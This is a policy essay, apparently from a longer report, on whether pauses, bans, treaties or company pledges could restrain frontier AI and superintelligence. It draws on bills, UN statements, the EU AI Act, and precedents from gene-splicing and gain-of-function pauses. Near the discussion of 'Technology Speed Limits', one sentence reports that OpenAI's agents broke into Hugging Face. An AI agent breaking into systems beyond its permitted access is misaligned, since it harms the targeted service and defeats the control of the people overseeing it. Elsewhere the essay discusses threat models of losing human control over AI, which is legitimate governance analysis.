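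Reason also makes a weaker objection, that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Laws against possessing nerve gas or building a private nuclear weapon also ban things for what they could do, because waiting for the harm would defeat the laws' purpose. The question is whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to be treated the same way.

ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, argued that a ban would sacrifice faster medical research, higher productivity and lower costs for families, and that stopping American work would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks". The bill does tell the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but American companies would have to stop without waiting for other countries.

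Some people who want to slow AI down share part of that worry. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 letter, has criticised the idea of a permanent ban adopted by one country alone. A permanent ban would remain even if researchers proved they could reliably control such a system, which is a problem for anyone whose concern is safety. A unilateral ban also leaves the danger in place if a rival government keeps developing the technology. Its defenders can answer that some country has to go first, and that the United States is the obvious one because most of the leading companies are there.

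Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design and build better AI in repeated rounds. He thought it might even attract Republicans. His proposal followed an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A narrower bill might avoid the dispute over how to define superintelligence, but "recursive self-improvement" is also hard to define, because engineers at AI companies already use AI for much of their work and legislators would have to decide how much AI assistance to allow.

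### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher propose a new law in a short speech. Bills introduced this way rarely pass without government support.

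Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others, and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November.

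The Welsh nationalist MP Ben Lake planned to make a similar case in a Commons debate on 26 October, calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems and an international agreement (Mansfield (2026), *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). The British campaign thus has cross-party support, unlike the American bill so far, but neither has its government's backing.

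### Declarations at the United Nations

In the annual debate of the UN General Assembly that September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway jointly published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

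The signatories declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing by independent evaluators before releasing a model. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The document contains no request to stop building anything, so signing it does not show support for a pause.

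FLI welcomed the call but thought it inadequate. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, asked governments to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt recursive self-improvement in particular (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). In 2023 FLI had defined the danger by comparison with GPT-4, which soon became out of date, but in 2026 it named a way of building AI, recursive self-improvement.

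On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, according to Aguirre, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

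The United States has still been willing to make a narrower agreement. The Center on International Cooperation describes one on AI incidents, made with China that September. Rivals can share information about accidents without giving up anything they want to build.

Two months later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants wanted frontier models kept under human control and shared computing power for poorer countries. Mia Mottley, Barbados's prime minister, said that every country should be able to build AI on its own terms. Countries that have little of a technology may see a general halt as a way of keeping it from them, a political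 difficulty that the bans on cloning never had.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary.

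The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but commits no one to them. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. In December the administration set deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

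The accord sets out how companies are to check their work but does not prohibit them from building anything, so it is neither a pause nor a red line. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence now have to explain that they don't mean ordinary AI, such as the software that answers questions on a government website.

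### Prohibitions already in force

The clearest legal red lines are in the European Union's AI Act, whose list of prohibited practices has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act bans using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm, to score citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or to build facial recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

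The Act justifies these prohibitions partly by harm and partly by human dignity, as the European protocol against cloning did. They all concern uses of AI. Developers may train a model of any capability, but the makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks.

The list has exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in public places to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, and the Act does not apply to national security. The record is also short, because regulators could not impose fines before August 2025 and many governments were late in naming the regulators. In March 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a further prohibition, on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. That addition responded to harm already happening, mostly to women and girls,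 and the tools had few public defenders.

### What the companies promised

AI companies drew some red lines themselves, and several have since moved them. The table gives the dates of the companies' own documents.

| Company | Original promise | Later change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms (*AI Principles*, June 2018) | Dropped the list of forbidden applications in February 2025 |
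| OpenAI | Not to allow its models in "military and warfare" (usage policy before 2024) | Removed the phrase on 10 January 2024 but still forbade using its models to develop weapons |
| OpenAI | Not to develop a model further if safeguards left it at "critical" risk (*Preparedness Framework*, December 2023) | Said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
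| Anthropic | To pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, September 2023) | Gave up the commitment to pause alone in February 2026 |

Google adopted its principles after employees protested against its work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. When the company dropped the list, its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave Time a similar reason for his company's new policy, saying that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Under that policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

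These explanations are self-serving but have some merit. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and staff, and may reduce the danger very little. But each company already knew it had competitors when it made its promise, so the same reasoning applied then, and a promise to pause that lapses when others don't pause was never much of a safeguard.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment, along with promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development", and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. The office does not mention that Anthropic had already rewritten its commitment. In 2024, sixteen companies also promised the British and South Korean governments that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds,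 so it can keep the promise by changing them.

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. At the same time, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which listed similar limits but included wording about lawful use that Anthropic had rejected. In just over two years, OpenAI had gone from forbidding military use to supplying models for classified networks.

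### Two kinds of objection to AI

Amodei's two refusals rested on different grounds. He called mass surveillance of citizens incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better software would not remove. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current AI is too unreliable, and a later model might be reliable enough.

Most of the case for a pause is about risk. The 2023 letter asked developers to wait until they were confident that the risks were manageable, and the 2025 statement would let superintelligence proceed once scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The condition of public support concerns who has the right to decide, rather than whether the technology is harmful or wrong in itself. Sanders also makes this argument when he says that a few companies cannot be left to settle humanity's future. A referendum could meet this objection even if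 the technology remained dangerous.

Sanders and Casar justify a permanent ban almost entirely by the danger of losing control, but a danger that researchers might one day remove is a better reason for a pause. President Clinton's commission on cloning had the opposite problem, since it gave safety as the reason to stop something that most opponents thought wrong on principle. Sanders and Casar could reply that nobody could ever prove that a system cleverer than its testers is safe, which would make their objection permanent in practice, though still about risk.

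Pope Leo XIV has made the clearest moral-boundary objections. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists on 30 October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. An AI judge that made fewer mistakes than human judges would not resolve this concern, because the objection is to people giving up a responsibility that belongs to them.

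Critics of that view can point out that defendants also have an interest in a correct verdict. If machines convicted fewer innocent people, keeping machines out of court would send some innocent people to prison for the sake of a principle. Supporters of the view can answer that a prisoner is owed a decision made by someone who can be held to account for it, and that human oversight need not mean ignoring a machine's output.

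Few industry leaders openly reject the principle that humans should stay in charge. Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, spoke in favour of human control. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and distinguished AI governing a society from AI completing a task such as driving a car.

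"Human control" can therefore unite people with different objections, as "safety" did in the disputes over cloning. People worried about risk want control because an uncontrolled system might do harm, and they would worry less if the system proved trustworthy, while people who share the Pope's view would still want humans to decide. This overlap has already brought rival governments together once. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is only a political statement, and neither government had to give up a system it admitted to wanting.

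### What surveys show

FLI's survey of 2,000 American adults, taken shortly before it published the 2025 statement, comes closest to separating the two kinds of objection. Transformer reports that 30 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and that the total was 64 per cent including those who would wait until it was proven safe and controllable. About a third of respondents therefore held an objection that evidence could answer. Probably no more than 30 per cent held a moral-boundary objection, since some of that group may doubt that anyone could make such a system safe. FLI paid for the survey and campaigns for a prohibition.

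Support for a ban depends heavily on the options a survey question offers. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. That was twice the share who chose "never" in FLI's survey, probably because many of the ban's supporters would have preferred a conditional ban if the question had included one. Slowing AI development is also popular. In April 2023, 69 per cent of more than 20,000 Americans polled by YouGov supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress.

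When the Pew Research Center asked about particular uses of AI in June 2025, the answers looked more like moral boundaries. Nearly three-quarters of American adults said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about six in ten said the same about deciding how to govern the country. Yet most accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather and searching for financial crimes. Pew did not ask whether people would change their minds if AI gave better advice, so some of these refusals may also reflect distrust of today's systems.

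## How long a red line or pause on frontier AI could last

Most Americans in those surveys wanted AI to slow down, but a pause that begins with public support can still end within months. The closest precedents are two pauses in biology. Both stopped research because of a poorly understood danger, and the people who called for them expected the work to resume.

### Two pauses that ended

By 1973 scientists could join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make human cells in a dish cancerous, and colleagues who knew more about infection persuaded him to call off the experiment.

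In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that used animal viruses. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, but Herzog and Parson found that everyone complied. One company that sold DNA-cutting enzymes asked buyers, in a notice enclosed with its shipments, not to use the enzymes for the postponed experiments (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

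In February 1975, 153 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether and how to resume the recombinant DNA experiments that scientists had paused. Some were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the pause would become a permanent ban. Paul Berg, one of the organizers, recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed using bacteria bred to be unable to survive outside the laboratory. The conference agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards and to keep the most dangerous experiments on hold.

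NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers the agency funded, but most private firms followed them too, partly to avoid the stricter rules in bills before Congress. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears were unlikely to come true. No organism had escaped from a laboratory, and NIH relaxed the rules. The pause lasted seven months if it ended with the Asilomar conference, or almost two years if it ended with the guidelines.

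The pause on gain-of-function research took longer to end. This research alters a virus or another infectious agent so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts, often to learn what natural strains might do. In 2011, teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had made a deadly bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year, but this did not satisfy their critics, and several safety lapses at US federal laboratories in 2014 added to the alarm.

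The US government stopped funding gain-of-function studies of influenza and two other respiratory viruses on 17 October 2014. Officials expected to need about a year to assess the risks and write new rules, but they took more than three. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky projects before funding them. The pause had affected only about two dozen experiments.

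Both pauses ended when officials had a procedure for sorting acceptable experiments from unacceptable ones, though nobody had shown that the danger was gone. Most of the evidence that gene splicing was safe came after scientists had resumed it.

The virus restriction returned in a stricter form after the Covid-19 pandemic, which the Trump administration blames on a laboratory leak. An executive order suspended the funding again in May 2025, and in July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited it with no end date. According to the policy, such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". The policy still bars only government funding, because stopping privately funded work would take a new law.

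Microbiologists object to the breadth of the new definitions. The American Society for Microbiology warned that ending some of the research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The definition covers work that makes a microbe more harmful or more transmissible if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and reviewers could reasonably disagree about which projects meet that criterion.

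### A survival estimate

A simple statistical method turns cases like these into a rough forecast. The yearly hazard, *h* = *d*/*T*, is roughly the chance that a restriction ends in any given year, where *d* is the number of restrictions that ended and *T* is the total number of years that all the restrictions were in force. If the hazard never changes, the chance that a restriction lasts *t* years is exp(−*ht*). A ban still in force adds years to *T* without adding to *d*.

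The table applies this method to eight restrictions, including the two pauses. Some of the dates are debatable. For bans still in force, the count of years ends in December 2026.

| Restriction | Type | Start | End | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene-splicing experiments | Pause | July 1974 | February 1975 | 0.6 |
| US funding of gain-of-function virus research | Pause | October 2014 | December 2017 | 3.2 |
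| Heart transplants at most centres | De facto moratorium | 1970 | 1980 | 10 |
| US funding of IVF research | De facto moratorium | 1980 | 1993 | 13 |
| Heart transplants in Japan | De facto moratorium | August 1968 | February 1999 | 30.5 |
| IVF in Costa Rica | Ban | March 2000 | February 2016 | 15.9 |
| Reproductive cloning in Britain | Ban | December 2001 | In force | 25 |
| Germline editing in Germany | Ban | December 1990 | In force | 36 |

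Six of the eight restrictions ended over a combined 134.2 years in force, so the hazard, or rate at which restrictions end, is about 0.045 a year. At that rate, a restriction has a 64 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 41 per cent chance of lasting twenty. Leaving out the two bans still in force would lower the ten-year figure to 44 per cent, but it would be a mistake because they are two of the three longest-lived cases. People who remember only the prohibitions that collapsed could easily make this mistake.

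The estimate changes far more when we separate the types of restriction. The chance of lasting ten years is about 0.5 per cent for the two pauses, or 2 per cent if the gene-splicing pause ran until June 1976. It is 57 per cent for the three de facto moratoria and 88 per cent for the three bans. Depending on which type they cited, a campaigner could therefore use this record to argue that a restriction on AI would almost certainly fail within a decade or that it would very probably survive one.

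The overall ten-year figure of 64 per cent depends heavily on the choice of cases, and these eight were not a random sample. At least six countries besides Britain and Germany have banned reproductive cloning for twenty years or more. Adding their laws would raise the figure to at least 79 per cent, although these countries were largely responding to the same event and hardly count as six separate tests. Adding proposed pauses that nobody adopted, such as the one in the 2023 letter on AI, would lower it sharply. Even if the eight were a random sample, six endings would be too few for a precise estimate, and a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 38 to 85 per cent.

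The estimate also wrongly assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a ban still in force is equally likely to end in any given year. A pause with a deadline is most likely to end at the deadline. Germany's ban on germline editing was very unlikely to end while nobody could edit an embryo, and it is more likely to end now. The estimate is still useful for rejecting two common claims, that technological restrictions never last and that a ban that works for cloning would work for anything. A better estimate for AI depends on which of these cases a limit on AI would resemble.

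### Technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, thinks people underestimate how often societies have held back from developing technologies, and he gives examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

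Maas argues that such cases are easy to miss because a weapon nobody built leaves little trace, while the failures of arms control are famous. When people notice an abandoned technology, they often assume it would never have worked. This warning applies to any list of cases, including the eight in the table. But his own list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments dropped partly because of their cost, and dropping a technology because it costs too much doesn't show restraint.

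Maas names several features that helped countries abandon a technology without an agreement. Development was long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way. A single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He wrote in August 2022 that these features were absent or weaker in AI. Companies have since sold each generation of models while building the next, so AI development now offers even more to sell along the way than it did then. Public wariness of AI is now considerable, and this is the only respect in which AI may have moved closer to the technologies that countries abandoned.

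*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises work by the research group AI Impacts on valuable technologies that people resisted. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build.

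These cases are good evidence against the idea that people always pursue a technology that is valuable enough. But as Korzekwa acknowledges, it isn't clear who had an incentive to pursue these technologies. No company could have charged the world for cooling the planet with geoengineering, whereas AI companies charge their customers. He expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and AI companies' revenue since then supports that expectation.

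Korzekwa also finds that restricting the use of a technology can slow its development, because builders improve with practice. Nuclear plants became cheaper as countries built more of them until about 1970, and then the trend reversed. AI companies that could not sell new models would also have less money to train the next ones, but he doubts the effect would be as strong for AI, since a company might develop a dangerous system without releasing it.

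A scientific taboo can break suddenly. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published an article on cooling the planet with reflective particles, and within about two years the number of papers on the subject had increased more than twentyfold. A few hundred climate scientists had maintained the taboo on such research, whereas AI already has a huge number of researchers who have built careers on it.

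Korzekwa also notes that people can tolerate less failure with AI than with nuclear power. If one country builds a nuclear plant that others consider unsafe, it adds only the danger of that plant. A single AI system beyond human control might endanger everyone, so a ban that most people obeyed could still fail completely. The ban on organ sales counts as lasting despite its black market, but a ban on superintelligence would not achieve its purpose if a black market existed.

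### Could rivals check each other?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty meant to meet that standard. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Their proposal relies on the fact that training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers.

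Under the proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but companies could no longer train models like many of the near-frontier ones of 2025, which took more than 10²⁴ operations to train.

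Fixed limits of this kind soon go out of date. Better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations, the draft's upper limit, would take 10²², its lower limit, after a little over four years, and would no longer need approval. Work that needed 16 chips at the start would need only one after about two and a half years.

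The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Research would also be much harder to police than chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard.

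The threefold yearly improvement might slow during a halt, since researchers test ideas on large computers and companies would have less reason to employ them. But progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation sevenfold by itself.

Regulators could instead convene experts regularly and lower the limit whenever a smaller training run matches an earlier model on a broad set of tests, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They point out that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without sending a new law through Parliament. Some of their other tools, such as chips that run only with a licence, would need hardware that is not ready.

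A limit of 10²⁴ operations would thus become more permissive every year without anyone voting to relax it, which is unusual for a law. What Germany's 1990 Embryo Protection Act forbids, for example, changes only if parliament amends it. Campaigners for a halt would have to win lower limits repeatedly just to keep the restriction as strict as it was at the start.

*The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same draft treaty, explains why starting late would make a halt harder to sustain. Inspectors do not need to monitor how people use today's models, because these are not catastrophically dangerous. Once a company has trained a model that is catastrophically dangerous, inspectors would also have to monitor its use, even on small groups of chips. The restriction would then burden many ordinary users as well as a few large developers.

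None of these mechanisms would matter unless governments first agreed to them. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from this that rivals will not see a deal as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. China could see a freeze on training as a way to preserve the American lead, while Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up that lead. Each government could therefore believe that it was the one losing out.

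Herzog and Parson's study of past bargaining moratoria suggests that rivals comply only if the terms are reasonably even-handed. The halt on nuclear tests met this condition because every nuclear power gave up the same act. Countries can also check for violations, since a large explosion is detectable from far away. In an AI halt, the United States and China would give up the same thing only if their companies were roughly equally advanced.

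### A year of AI progress

Time matters more in AI than it did in the biological cases. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between only those two countries might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. The gene-splicing pause lasted seven months without giving any country a strategic lead over another, but an American pause on AI of the same length would use up the entire estimated lead.

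If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, a one-year pause might now forgo as much progress as a two-year pause would have before. Each month of delay would then prevent more progress, which strengthens the case for a pause if that progress is dangerous, but it would also put a company or country further behind a rival that kept going.

A pause may also slow the learning that would allow it to end. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because it is irreversible, while waiting delays benefits that people want sooner. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

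On that basis, the paper concludes that the 2023 call for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That breach weakens the claim about harm, but it does not prove that a six-month pause in 2023 would have helped, since researchers could not have studied agents that did not yet exist.

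The same difficulty affects geoengineering, where opponents stop experiments because nobody has shown that the technique is safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. To avoid this, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes allowing some AI work during a global halt, such as using specialised systems in medicine, and allowing more as understanding improves. The halt would end when people had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, which the paper estimates would take years or decades.

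Scher and colleagues have similar conditions in mind, including a research field that has been solving safety problems for years and a consensus that its methods work. These conditions are much harder to meet than the ones that ended the biological pauses. The scientists at Asilomar needed only a way to sort experiments by risk, and they could adapt precautions that other laboratories already used for dangerous microbes. Researchers have no equivalent proven precautions for an AI system more capable than they are.

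### Four proposals compared

The proposals made since 2023 differ too much for a single forecast about "a ban on AI" to cover them all. The table compares four of them on the factors from the medical cases that seem most relevant, and on profit, military rivalry and the concentrated supply of chips.

| Proposal | Existing users who would lose something | Profit at stake | Military rivalry | Clarity of the line | Would chip controls help? | If nobody acts |
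| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timed pause on training | Few at first, as current models keep running | Very large | Strong | Good for a limit on computation, until methods improve | Yes | Lapses |
| Ban on superintelligence | None, unless it covers current models | Very large | Strong | Poor | Yes, while training needs many chips | Stays |
| Ban on one use of AI | Usually few | Usually small | Weak, except for weapons and spying | Often good | No | Stays |
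| Company pledge | Few | Large for the company | Strong if armed forces are customers | The company defines it | No | Stays until the company changes it |

A timed pause on training would probably expire on schedule or be lifted early. Its supporters would have to win a vote to extend it, against companies with a great deal of money at stake, and the pause would lapse if they failed. If one country paused alone, pressure to end the pause would grow as its rivals caught up. A pause by the United States alone would be unlikely to last more than about a year.

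A temporary pause could be renewed, however. When governments negotiated the World Trade Organization's rules on patents and copyright in the 1990s, they could not agree whether to allow a certain type of complaint, so they suspended such complaints for five years. By the end of 2015 they had repeatedly extended the suspension without settling the dispute, because the delay suited most members. An AI pause could last in the same way if the United States and China each feared what the other would do when it ended.

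A ban on superintelligence might stay in force for decades and still achieve little. If it covered only systems far beyond today's, nobody would lose an existing product. The same was true of the early bans on human cloning, which is one reason they met so little resistance. But AI companies would approach superintelligence gradually, so there would be no moment when they had obviously broken the ban, as there would be if someone cloned a child.

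Legislators could weaken a ban on superintelligence without repealing it by letting regulators interpret the term narrowly, much as British ministers defined "genetic modification" in a way that left out mitochondrial donation. If the ban instead covered abilities that current models already have, as the precursor clause in the Sanders and Casar bill appears to, millions of customers would lose access to those abilities on the day it took effect. It would then probably be repealed or narrowed within a few years, if it passed at all.

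Bans on particular uses of AI have the best chance of lasting. An employer barred from using AI to guess employees' moods gives up very little, and the law can describe the forbidden act. The EU's prohibitions have no end date, and most of them could plausibly last twenty years. Compliance is less certain, because some banned acts are easy to commit. Many people may break the ban on making sexual images of people without their consent, since anyone with the right software can make them.

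Limits on military uses of AI are likely to be harder to maintain than other limits. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly continued to develop them. A ban on autonomous weapons would give governments a similar reason to cheat, and an inspector might be unable to tell whether a person or a program had chosen a drone's target. Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is more likely to last, since it requires neither side to give up much.

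Company pledges have been the shortest-lived. OpenAI's promise on critical risk lasted 16 months, Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29, and Google's promise on weapons lasted 80. These figures cover only pledges that companies are known to have weakened, so the average for all pledges must be longer. But a company can change its policy quickly, and it has the most reason to do so when keeping the promise starts to hurt its business.

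The gene-splicing pause was also voluntary, and nobody broke it. The scientists had agreed to stop together, most of them depended on the same few funders, and none could sell the results for years. AI companies would need something similar to make their pledges hold, such as an agreement that applied to all of them and a government willing to punish the first to leave.

### The best cases for a long ban and a short one

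Nuclear power is the best argument that a ban on more capable AI could last for decades. Public opposition and strict regulation kept most American companies from building new plants for a generation, even though the technology worked and was very valuable. This happened without a world government or a police state. The industry's skills and supply chains declined, and other countries did not simply take over the innovation the United States gave up.

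A halt on AI could sustain itself in a similar way. If companies could not train larger models, investors would move their money and researchers would find other work, which would slow the improvements that make a limit on computation outdated. The public would keep the models it already used and miss out only on systems it had never had. Regulators would also have reason to be cautious, because people blame officials for approving something that goes wrong but rarely notice when officials block something useful.

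Accidents could sustain opposition to frontier AI. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and that many people saw Chernobyl as evidence of more than a bad reactor design. After a serious AI disaster, a government might make a ban permanent before companies could argue that better engineering would prevent another. Such a ban would need to cover the United States and China and begin while training still required thousands of traceable chips.

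A ban might be short because that condition has not been met. The two governments have not agreed to halt anything, and the chips that inspectors would have to find are spreading. Even with a treaty, each side would worry that the other had a hidden project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders might at some point have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A rumour of cheating might be enough to end the halt, even if it was false.

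Pressure from patients could also end a pause. For years there were no families who had benefited from cloning and would defend it, but AI already helps doctors detect cancer and scientists look for drugs. If a more capable model seemed likely to find a cure for a fatal disease, patients would campaign for permission to train it, as IVF patients campaigned in Britain and Alabama. Allowing specialised medical systems during the pause, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes, would satisfy some of them, but not those who believed that only a more general system could help.

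The case for a short ban is stronger when one country halts alone, because the drawbacks would begin at once and rivals could remove most of the benefit within months. A verified halt by the United States and China would have a reasonable chance of lasting a decade, because each would lose its main reason to race. Lasting twenty years would be much harder, because training methods would keep improving and even a well-run inspection system might not be able to stop that.
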